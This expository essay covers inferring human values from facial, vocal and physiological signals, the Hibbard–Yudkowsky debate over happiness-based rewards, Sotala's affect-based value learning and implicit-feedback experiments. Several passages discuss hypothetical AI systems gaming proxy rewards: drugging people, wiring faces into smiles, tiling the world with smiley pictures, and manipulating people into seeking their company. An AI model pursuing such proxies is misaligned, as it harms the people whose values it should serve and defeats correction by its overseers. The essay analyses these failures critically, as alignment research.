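# Inferring human values from emotional and physiological signals, and how suppressed emotion misleads

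## Emotional signals, values and the steps between them

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence and then acts on it. Most of that evidence is speech or behaviour, such as what people choose to do or buy. Some researchers propose adding emotional signals, which are observable signs of emotion such as facial expression, tone of voice, posture, bodily arousal or brain activity. These signals could help because people tend to get upset about things they care about, but people also hide emotions, fake them, and feel things they would not want anyone to act on.

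A dinner guest tastes a dish and dislikes it, but she smiles at the cook and says it is lovely. If someone asked her about it the next day, she would say that she cares far more about the friendship than about the food.

Her smile is the emotional signal. Her distaste is the felt emotion, the emotion a person actually has, whether or not it shows. The distaste comes from an appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event against their goals. She hoped for a good meal and did not get one. Her view the next day is her considered preference, what she endorses once she has reflected and knows the relevant facts.

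An AI system planning the next dinner would put the same dish on the menu if it assumed the smile was sincere. A system with better sensors might correctly detect the guest's distaste and warn the cook that she did not like the food, which is exactly what she was trying to prevent. Although the fake smile is not evidence about the food, it is decent evidence of what she values, because she smiled for the sake of the friendship.

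### The chain from signal to value

Concluding from a person's smile that they value a friendship takes three inferences: from the signal to the felt emotion, from the felt emotion to the appraisal behind it, and from the appraisal to the person's considered preference. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

Display rules, the social norms about which emotions people may show, to whom and how strongly, make it harder to infer felt emotion from its signals. To study how children learn these rules, psychologists give them disappointing gifts. *Emotion Regulation Profiles Using Multiple Components and Contexts* describes a version in which a child ranks four small objects and is told to expect the favourite as a gift, but an assistant hands over the least favourite. The assistant sits at the table doing paperwork for sixty seconds, then leaves the child alone for sixty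 more. Coders score happiness, sadness and anger from the video every ten seconds. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* reports an earlier experiment in which preschoolers who unwrapped an undesirable gift in front of the experimenter smiled more than those who unwrapped one alone. Both groups received an undesirable gift, so the extra smiling is hard to attribute to liking it. Older children, according to *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes*, smile politely whether or not they appreciate the present.

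The guest at dinner is practising suppression, which is holding back the outward signs of an emotion that she still feels. She is also displaying a faked emotion, one that a person does not feel or feels less strongly than they show. Psychologists call this combination a "masking smile", and *Methodological Variations to Explore Conflicting Results* deals with such smiles, which people use to conceal a negative emotion. She could also have tried reappraisal, which is changing how one thinks of an event and so what one feels. *Beyond the more-is-better assumption* describes the psychologist James Gross's model, in which reappraisal changes the meaning of a situation before the emotional response has fully formed, while suppression acts on the display after the response has started. If the guest reminds herself that the cook spent all afternoon on this dish, her distaste itself may fade, and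 her smile may then be sincere. A camera could record the same pleasant face in both cases, even though her feelings would be different.

The European Union's AI Act draws a legal boundary at this same step. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's explanatory *Recital 18*, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes detecting an obvious expression such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, a trade-press report by Biometric Update on the official guidelines, explains that noticing someone's smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system concludes that the person is happy.

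A system that knows the guest feels distaste still has to work out what the distaste is about. Appraisal theory, as *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises it, holds that an emotion usually arises when a person evaluates an event, consciously or not, as relevant to some concern. The emotion is positive if the event advances the concern and negative if it gets in the way. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning* gives the example of a traffic jam, which can infuriate a driver who is late and leave an unhurried one unmoved. This link between emotions and concerns is the best reason to think that emotions carry information about values. Inferring the concern from the emotion is harder than predicting the emotion from the concern, because many concerns can produce the same emotion.

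Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, try to do it with formal logic. They observe that machine-learning systems can tell types of emotion apart but cannot infer the inner state that caused the emotion, and they fill the gap with background knowledge about the event. In their model, person *i* feels joy about an action *a* with respect to a value *v* when she holds *v* as a value, believes that *v* is true now, and believes that it was false before the action:

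joy_i(a, v) = B_i(v ∧ ⟨−a⟩¬v) ∧ Val_i(v)

Here B_i stands for what she believes, ⟨−a⟩ for the state before the action, and Val_i(v) for her having the value. An observer who sees the emotion without knowing *v* can infer only a list of candidate values. For example, if a user gets upset when she drops a cup of coffee, a robot can infer that she cares about the cup or the coffee. If she later drops an empty cup and does not mind, the robot can rule out the cup.

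That last step treats a lack of visible emotion as evidence that the user doesn't care. If a user loved the cup but hid her distress, the robot would rule out the right answer. Luo and colleagues allow later observations to overturn a conclusion, but the user would have to show her distress at some point.

The remaining step is to infer the person's considered preference from the appraisal, and better sensing helps little with this. An appraisal measures an event against a goal but doesn't show how that goal ranks against the person's others. The guest wanted a good meal and also wanted to keep a friend, but her distaste bears only on the meal. People's reactions can also conflict with their own standards. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a philosophy paper, discusses finding something funny while judging that it is not. It adds that the reaction can be out of line even with your own sense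 of humour, as when something that would not normally amuse you briefly does.

Felt emotion still matters to considered preference, because people do not have a finished list of their values to consult. According to the essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, they have a best guess and revise it, often after getting something they thought they wanted and finding it disappointing. If the guest felt miserable at all of these dinners, she might reasonably start to question the friendship.

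### What the instruments record

Sensors mostly help with the first inference, and even there they work indirectly. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* lists five components of an emotional episode: appraisal, subjective feeling, a tendency to act, bodily activation and outward expression. In *Human Emotion Recognition*, a review of sensors, Dzedzickis, Kaklauskas and Bucinskas (2020) note that researchers usually learn about subjective feeling only by asking people. A machine therefore has to infer the felt emotion from the other components.

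| Signal | What the instrument records |
|---|---|
| Facial movement | Camera: the changing shape of the face. Electrodes over facial muscles (electromyography): their electrical activity |
| Vocal tone | Microphone: pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality |
| Posture | Camera or depth sensor: the position of head, trunk and limbs |
| Heart rate | Electrodes on the skin (electrocardiography): the heart's electrical activity. Optical sensor: changes in blood volume under the skin |
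| Skin conductance | Electrodes, often on the fingers: how easily current passes, which increases with sweating |
| Pupil size | Eye-tracking camera: the diameter of the pupil, which also changes with the light |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrodes on the scalp: small voltage changes that come from activity in the brain |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Light sources and detectors on the head: blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain |
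| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Magnetic scanner: changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain |

Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Such reactions serve as implicit feedback when a system records and learns from them even though the person did not give them as instructions or ratings.

Emotions vary in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and in arousal, which is how activated the body is regardless of valence. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cautions that different measurements are sensitive to different dimensions. Skin conductance, for example, rises with arousal, but Dzedzickis and colleagues name the lack of information about valence as its main drawback. If the guest's skin conductance jumps at the first bite, she may be delighted or appalled. Facial measures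 do better on valence. In *Read My Face*, an experiment in which people looked at pictures, electrical activity in the facial muscles had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how pleasant the pictures were. For software that reads faces from video, the correlation was 0.63.

The signals also have different practical limits. EEG tracks brain activity with very fine timing but locates it poorly, as *A-Situ* points out. fMRI locates activity much better but lags by seconds because blood flow responds slowly. Baseline skin conductance drifts with temperature and skin dryness, so researchers look for short peaks above it.

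The usual argument for measuring physiological signals is that people control their movements and voices and so can easily manipulate them. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Channels Using Graph Neural Network* gives this reason, and Dzedzickis and colleagues likewise describe the electrical properties of skin as outside conscious control. People can't make their fingers sweat on command, but suppressing an emotion may still change the body's signals.

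### Why behaviour is not enough

Value-learning systems have plenty of behaviour to learn from. One reason to add heart rates is a theoretical result showing how little can be inferred about people's values from behaviour alone.

The standard method for inferring values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would make sense of a person's recorded actions. It usually assumes that the person acts rationally, apart from some random errors, but real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

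One model represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. All of the person's rationality, biases and errors are in the planner. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

Say the cook offers a second helping and the guest accepts. At least three pairs explain it.

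- A rational guest with reward R, where accepting scores 1 and declining scores 0. Her planner picks the highest score, so she accepts.
- An anti-rational guest with reward −R, where accepting scores −1 and declining scores 0. Her planner picks the lowest score, so she accepts.
- An indifferent guest, for whom both options score 0. Her planner returns "accept" whatever the reward function is.

The behaviour is identical, but a helpful system should respond differently in each case: bring more food, take the plate away, or do nothing. Watching her at more meals would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply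 ignore its input and always return the observed policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second and third guests, silly as they may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Turning (p, R) into its anti-rational twin adds little more than two minus signs, so this measure cannot separate a reward function from its exact opposite. The indifferent pair is close to the shortest possible, since any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain the information in that behaviour. The explanation that humans would find reasonable has to specify much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

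The results about the twin and the indifferent pair are proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than these two, but they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. A sceptic could dispute the conjecture but would still have no way to separate R from −R.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes such sets of preferences as "prediction-identical". A system that only forecasts the guest's next move could use any of them, but the choice matters once the system acts on her behalf. The problem has persisted since 2017. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites several later papers on how far behaviour determines a reward function, and extends the question to an agent's beliefs about how the world works.

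### What emotion could add, and what it has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example that doesn't depend on irrationality. Alice is playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

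The theorem applies to any kind of output, including emotional signals, even though these can seem to reveal the code. The guest who took a second helping might have liked the food or might have liked the cook, and a flash of distaste seems to rule out the food. But if we add her grimace and sweating to the record of what she does, then for any reward function there is still a planner that produces the longer record. Her distaste might mark a low reward, it might be a reflex with no bearing on her reward, or she might seek the sensation out, as people do with very hot chillies.

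Choosing between those readings requires a normative assumption, meaning one about which parts of a person's behaviour express values and which are errors. It can't be derived from observed behaviour. For example, we might assume that felt displeasure counts against an outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share many such assumptions, which would explain how we routinely judge each other's motives and often agree.

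The post *Normative assumptions* shows how much we already rely on emotion to judge what people value. People who have just heard a high number will pay more for a product than people who have heard a low one, and nearly everyone calls that a bias. Suppose instead that the seller compliments one buyer and insults another, and the complimented buyer pays more. That seems less like a bias. If the exchange is going to be broadcast, paying less to someone who insulted you looks perfectly rational. The shift in price could be the same each time, but we judge it differently depending on whether we think something the buyer cares about is at stake, and we use the presence of strong emotion to decide that.

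The post therefore suggests training AI systems to recognise the main human emotions before letting them interpret what people say about their values. It rightly concedes that this still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to label the emotions. Every rival method also needs a normative assumption, such as that people choose rationally, so needing one is no particular objection to using emotional signals. But a specific assumption can cause problems even when it seems harmless. A system that counted felt displeasure against an outcome, without any sense of what else the dinner guest cares about, would rank the food above the friend.

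Researchers make different assumptions about how emotional signals relate to values. The boldest view, which Bill Hibbard's proposal to build AI around human happiness shares, is that emotion itself shows what people value. Engineers who train robots and other learning systems on faces, voices and gaze need to assume only that a reaction is useful implicit feedback on the task at hand. Other researchers look for preferences in brain activity. A more cautious view is that a reaction means little until it is part of a model of what the person believes, wants and is willing to show. These views differ on four points: whether signals show what people feel, how suppression and faking affect those signals, whether a suppressed reaction or a considered judgement is the person's value when the two conflict, and what happens when a system starts acting to improve the signal.

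## The view that emotion shows what people value

The boldest version of this view is that valuing something mostly consists of feeling a certain way about it. If so, a system that could read people's feelings would come close to reading their values. There are good arguments for this view, even though the dinner guest's fake smile makes it sound naive.

Choices can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who went only by their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes they were unhappy, in which case their facial expressions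 would have been better evidence of what they wanted.

People also respond emotionally to situations that nobody has met before, where a record of past choices gives little guidance. The psychologists Roseman and Smith, whom Sotala quotes, explain that emotions depend on how a person appraises an event, so the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees them as a loss. If people could one day clone themselves, a man who wanted to do so and believed he had lost the ability would also be sad.

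Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks that nothing can learn without values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage the rest. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he says that in humans we call those values emotions. He concluded that engineers should give machines emotions too, and base them on ours.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules such as the three laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey, which start with a ban on harming humans. He thought that laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the idea of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, searching them for loopholes. He thought it safer to build machines that want people to be happy, and he proposed three steps.

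1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They wire the result permanently into more intelligent machines as a built-in reward. These machines learn by reinforcement, which means that they try things and do more of whatever earns reward.
3. The machines also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and the predictions become part of the reward. Hibbard would add predictions of health and wealth.

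The third step is important because a machine that responded only to the facial expressions it saw would stop a nurse from vaccinating a crying child, while one that predicted how the child would be doing in a year might let the nurse continue.

Hibbard himself warned against using a single number such as average human happiness, because the machine might then earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose nine people score 8 out of 10 for happiness and one scores 2. The average is 7.4, and if the unhappy person dies it rises to 8. Hibbard's model was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. In a 2006 email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, he added conditions to keep such deaths from being rewarded, such as counting the dead as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. If the dead person scores 0, the death lowers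 the average to 7.2, so the machine has no reason to cause it.

He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any self-interested values. Even a machine that loved people might insist on their company, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. It would then try to attract company without forcing itself on anyone. That is only partly reassuring, since a machine can manipulate people into wanting its company.

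### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

Hibbard's main critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On a public mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard (2003) answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* with a rule that would require any learning machine above a certain computing power to start with human happiness as its only source of reward, and to recognise that happiness with software trained by experts in human behaviour.

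Yudkowsky replied that a happiness drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy this rule, and so would quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, and by then it would be too late to correct it.

Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a simple stimulus-response machine, which is not intelligent. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would come to equate happiness with things like a loving family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger, drug addiction and the like. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own basic rewards, but that he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

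This example assumes what Hibbard needs to show. He cares about his wife, and the happy voice matters to him because it is hers. If a machine's only reward is hearing a happy voice, a machine with a better model of the world will also learn that a recording can supply one.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with the reward Hibbard proposed would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on Hibbard's side, calls this view the majority lay opinion.

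In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay that grew out of the quarrel, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. He illustrated this with a story whose source he had never managed to find. In the story, Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of forest with tanks and 50 without. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

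The network could tell all of those pictures apart, but it had grouped them in a way that fitted the training examples and wasn't what anyone wanted. There are always many such groupings. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each could count as a smile or not, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible definitions of "smile". A labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining definitions, so labels alone could single out one definition only if somebody labelled every possible image. In practice, the definition a network learns depends mostly on its built-in biases, and nothing guarantees that they match ours. Yudkowsky had written in an email that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

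More training may not fix this. Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn to tell smileys from faces, but they can do so only if someone includes smileys in the training. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so it never gets the feedback that these don't count. Once it can make them, its creators' frowns will weigh very little against the enormous number of smileys.

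In the email that opened the 2006 exchange, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that two years earlier he had replaced the permanent wiring in his design with two learning processes that run together. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process currently recognises it. In his last email, Hibbard argued that this solves the smiley problem, because humans overwhelmingly agree that a smiley is not a human, and a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with humans will learn to classify as they do.

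Yudkowsky thought that this only moved the problem, because the machine now has to recognise agreement, and tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. Hibbard is right that there is a human consensus about smileys, and a superintelligence would surely know about it. But his argument works only if the machine's reward depends on the real consensus, and the two men disagreed about whether engineers can arrange that.

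Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments under *Magical Categories*. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would have to form reliable abstractions, so it would not mistake happy faces for happy people, but it might still turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal. This seems right, and it answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, because a machine can understand that smiles and happiness differ and still pursue smiles if its designers rewarded smiles.

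### A wrong category or a wrong target

Yudkowsky's examples support two objections. The first is that the machine may learn the wrong category, so that its happiness detector responds to things that are not happy people, such as the mannequins and the smileys. Nobody in those scenarios is happy, so a correct detector would not detect happiness.

The other objection is that happiness may be the wrong target even for a machine that detects it perfectly. People on the drug euphoride feel wonderful, and a detector would correctly register that, but most of us would not want to live that way. One commenter under *Magical Categories* thought Yudkowsky should have used the example of an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply, because the smileys are so implausible that they distract from the point.

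One of Yudkowsky's examples falls between the two. He imagines a machine that has learned the category "smile" exactly as Hibbard would define it, and that rips off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts copying them. Its smile detector works, but Hibbard wanted to reward happiness, and these people are not happy. The mistake here is to infer felt emotion from the signal, whereas with the drug it is to infer considered preference from felt emotion.

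Designers can partly address a wrong category by adding unusual examples, continuing to correct the system and training it on more than one kind of signal. Hibbard accepted part of this criticism. He repudiated permanent wiring and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Some difficulty remains because new technology produces cases that old examples don't settle. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have shown an AI whether switching off her life support was murder.

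Greater accuracy does not help if the machine has the wrong target. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, argued in June 2006 that a machine that met all of Hibbard's conditions could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He said most people would describe those who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work as satisfied with life, but not someone in permanent artificial ecstasy. The machine, he said, would learn to make the same judgement.

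Powell said that he would never switch on someone's pleasure centres because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine considered only what makes them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that their whole way of living expresses them too.

This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up much of the original idea. In 2001 Hibbard wanted the machine to read happiness from faces, voices and posture. By 2006 he wanted it to consider everything people say and do, and to judge their lives as most people would. The drugged person's face and voice would show bliss, and Hibbard wanted the machine to overrule that evidence. What counts as happiness then depends on a shared judgement about what makes a good life, and the emotional signal is one piece of evidence among several.

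In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard still agreed that AI with general, human-like abilities poses existential risks and needs careful work to go well.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Kaj Sotala, who worked at Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to define human values and thought emotion was part of the definition. Hibbard, by contrast, wanted to reward a machine for people's happiness.

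He objects that the usual definition treats a preference as a black box. Economists can record that a person picks A over B without knowing why, but it is hard to extend a preference to a new case without knowing the reasons for it. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A system given only the fact that landowners wanted control of the air above their land could not have worked out that most would lose very little by giving it up.

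Sotala borrows his alternative from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what a learner gets at a particular moment. The value function scores a situation by the reward the learner can expect from then on:

V(s) = expected total of future rewards, starting from situation *s* and following policy π

The policy π is the learner's way of choosing actions. An invitation to dinner has value because it leads to a meal and an evening with friends, even though the invitation itself isn't tasty.

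To use such scores, a learner has to group situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala points to a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented screens with similar value as close together even when they looked different. He suggests that human concepts form in a similar way, and that our values are concepts covering situations in which we have received reward. We come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain records how good they are at least partly through affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. For someone who has had many good evenings with friends, the idea of friendship itself feels good.

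Some evidence supports this view. High-school students' feelings about health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes but come to like them when they are short of salt, as one would expect if the feeling tracks current value. Affect also spreads backwards from an event to whatever leads up to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may first avoid the zoo, and later any situation in which a friend might suggest going there. Reinforcement learners update their value functions in much the same way.

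Moral judgements also seem to fit this view. Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception. Most people condemned it at once and then offered reasons, such as birth defects, that the story had already ruled out. If their disapproval had come from those reasons, it should have gone away when the reasons turned out not to apply.

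All this shows that feelings influence choices and change with circumstances, but not that they encode a value function. People can also want things they don't like, and Sotala focuses on liking mainly because it seems intuitively closer to what matters to us. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

In a November 2025 interview, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever likened emotions to a value function because they indicate how well you are doing partway through a task, according to the essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*. He discussed a brain-damage patient who reportedly lost his emotions and had trouble with everyday decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reasonably questions this example because the damage may have impaired the man's thinking as well as his emotions.

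Sotala's value learner would first work out what a person finds rewarding, such as food, company or the absence of pain. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use this map to rank possible outcomes. If an outcome's ranking was uncertain, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in that outcome, and so how they would come to value it. Where values conflicted, it would try to predict how the person would resolve the conflict by thinking it over.

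On its own, this would be as vulnerable to euphoride as Hibbard's design was, because the AI could raise the person's reward by rewiring their brain. Sotala therefore has the AI use the same map to check, before each action, whether the person, given their values, would approve of the AI taking it. If the person would not approve of the rewiring, the AI may not do it, however happy they would be afterwards.

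This answer is better than Hibbard's because it does not need a definition of happiness that excludes drugs. It also works for the dinner, since the guest's map would include both her distaste for the dish and her affection for the cook. A system that checked whether revealing her distaste fit her values would keep quiet. But the approval is reliable only if the map is accurate. A system that had mistaken her politeness for enthusiasm would confidently approve the wrong things.

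Sotala's framework can represent a drug addict's wish to quit as bad feelings about being a drug user, but he admits that it does not fully explain inner conflict, or why people act against what they want for themselves. He thinks it would need to borrow from theories in which separate parts of the mind pursue short-term and long-term rewards. The framework also yielded no new testable predictions, and it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. This result is a problem for the strongest form of the view because it suggests that some moral judgement comes from reasoning that affect does not explain.

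### Checking the psychology first

Any account like Sotala's is only as reliable as the psychology behind it. When he published it, large replication projects were failing to reproduce many published results in psychology and other fields. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, called for a similar project on the neuropsychology of human values before anyone builds AI on it.

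They are sympathetic to the general approach. An AI that starts with a roughly correct picture of human values can learn the rest from fewer examples, so it should do less harm while learning. A wrong picture could presumably have the opposite effect. They therefore want researchers to identify the "linchpin" results that support a whole body of work and replicate those first.

Sarma and colleagues first suggest examining the findings behind theories of emotion, where researchers disagree on basic points. Some hold that emotions come from inherited programs that evolution has conserved. Others, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and she argues that parts of the older literature rest on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. Repeating experiments will not settle all of these disputes, because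 the two camps can accept the same result and interpret it differently. For such cases, Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops and structured debate among experts. Their paper is a short call to action and includes no replications.

The dispute matters from the first step of Hibbard's plan, in which machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. If emotions are inherited programs, a system trained on some people has a fair chance of reading other people's emotions. If people construct emotions socially, the same expression may go with different feelings in different places, and the system would have to learn much more about each person before it could identify who is happy.

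## Faces, voices and gaze as feedback for training machines

Engineers can train a robot from people's faces if the people watching it frown more often after it makes a mistake than after it gets something right. They don't have to settle what a frown means everywhere, or whether emotions make up a person's values.

Even a weak signal of this kind can be useful, because people rarely give feedback on purpose. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and add that asking too often can make users less satisfied. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and tell off automatic doors. The researchers expect a minute of such reactions to carry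 less information than a minute of deliberate teaching, and to be harder to interpret, but reacting takes no effort and people do it even when they aren't trying to teach.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They note that implicit feedback, unlike a rating, needs an extra step to translate a measurement of the person into a score that a machine can learn from. This is tricky because the measurement also depends on the person's state, such as how tired they are or how much they know about the task.

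### Learning what a reaction is worth

Engineers usually build this translation in three steps.

1. People watch a machine do a task for which the researchers already have a measure of success. A camera or microphone records how they react.
2. The researchers fit a model that predicts the measure of success from the reaction.
3. They apply the model to new reactions and use its predictions as the reward, either to train a machine or to rank things it has done.

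In the first step, researchers measure success by checking the model's predictions against the ground truth. Some use brain signals such as EEG and fNIRS in the same way.

This procedure goes from signal to value without first identifying an emotion. The network that Cui and colleagues built, for example, maps movements of the face and head directly to a reward. Engineers don't have to solve the difficult problem of recognising emotions, but their choice of ground truth determines in advance what counts as good. A model trained to predict a game score learns which facial expressions go with a high score, whatever else the people may be feeling.

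### Mario at the museum

For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues ran an unusually large experiment at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing one key when it did well and another when it did badly. The researchers kept the data from 498 of the 561 people who took part.

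A camera filmed each visitor, but the program learned only from the keys they pressed. The researchers told roughly half the visitors that it would also learn from their faces, with happy expressions counting as reward and sad ones as punishment. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked them against relatives or friends training their own programs in the same room.

Afterwards the researchers cut out two seconds of video around each key press, about 207,000 clips in all, and trained a neural network to work out from the face which key the person had pressed. The key press was the ground truth. They tested the network on people who were not in its training data, and it chose the right key this often:

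| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that faces count | 66% | 73% |
| Told that faces count | 70% | 78% |

Random guessing is right about half the time, so even ordinary faces carried some information. Visitors who thought their faces counted as feedback moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. The network was most accurate for people who were competing and using their faces deliberately, and least accurate for those behaving most naturally.

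Predicting key presses is easier than teaching with the predictions. A program of this kind keeps an estimate R̂ of how the trainer will rate each action in each situation, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. In simplified form, each piece of feedback *h*, which is +1 or −1, moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

R̂ ← R̂ + α(h − R̂)

Here α sets how far the estimate moves. If a face-reading network supplies *h* and is right with probability *p*, a good action receives average feedback of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At 78% accuracy that is 0.56 instead of 1, and at 66% it is 0.32. The sign is still correct, so with enough repetition the program should learn which actions are good, if the errors are random.

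Fifteen minutes may not be enough repetition. Li and colleagues replayed their recordings with the network's predictions in place of the real key presses, and in three of the four groups the program learned little better than it did from random feedback. In the group where the network was 78% accurate, the program reached a game score of about 10, against about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, reduced to positive or negative. They call the two scores close, which seems to understate the gap. The simulation was also easier than real use because it applied the network only when someone had pressed a key, whereas a system in a home would first have to work out whether a smile had anything to do with the robot.

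### Watching a taxi lose money

The museum visitors knew they were teaching. Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach, so they told their 17 participants, mostly computer science students, only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Each participant watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. It earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and the participants' own pay rose and fell with its earnings. The researchers gave them poker chips to make the money feel real and let them choose their vehicle, although the choice changed only how it looked. The taxi was designed to perform poorly, so after each pickup or collision it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars.

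The taxi's score was the ground truth. Nobody can directly observe what a participant wants, so Cui and colleagues used the payments to make it likely that participants wanted a high score. This assumption is normative, but fairly safe when people stand to lose their own money.

Before training a network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ:

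τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Three objects make three pairs, so someone who gets two pairs right and one wrong scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Random guessing averages 0. Even the six researchers, who had designed the experiment, averaged only 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one clearly better than chance, while one did worse than chance.

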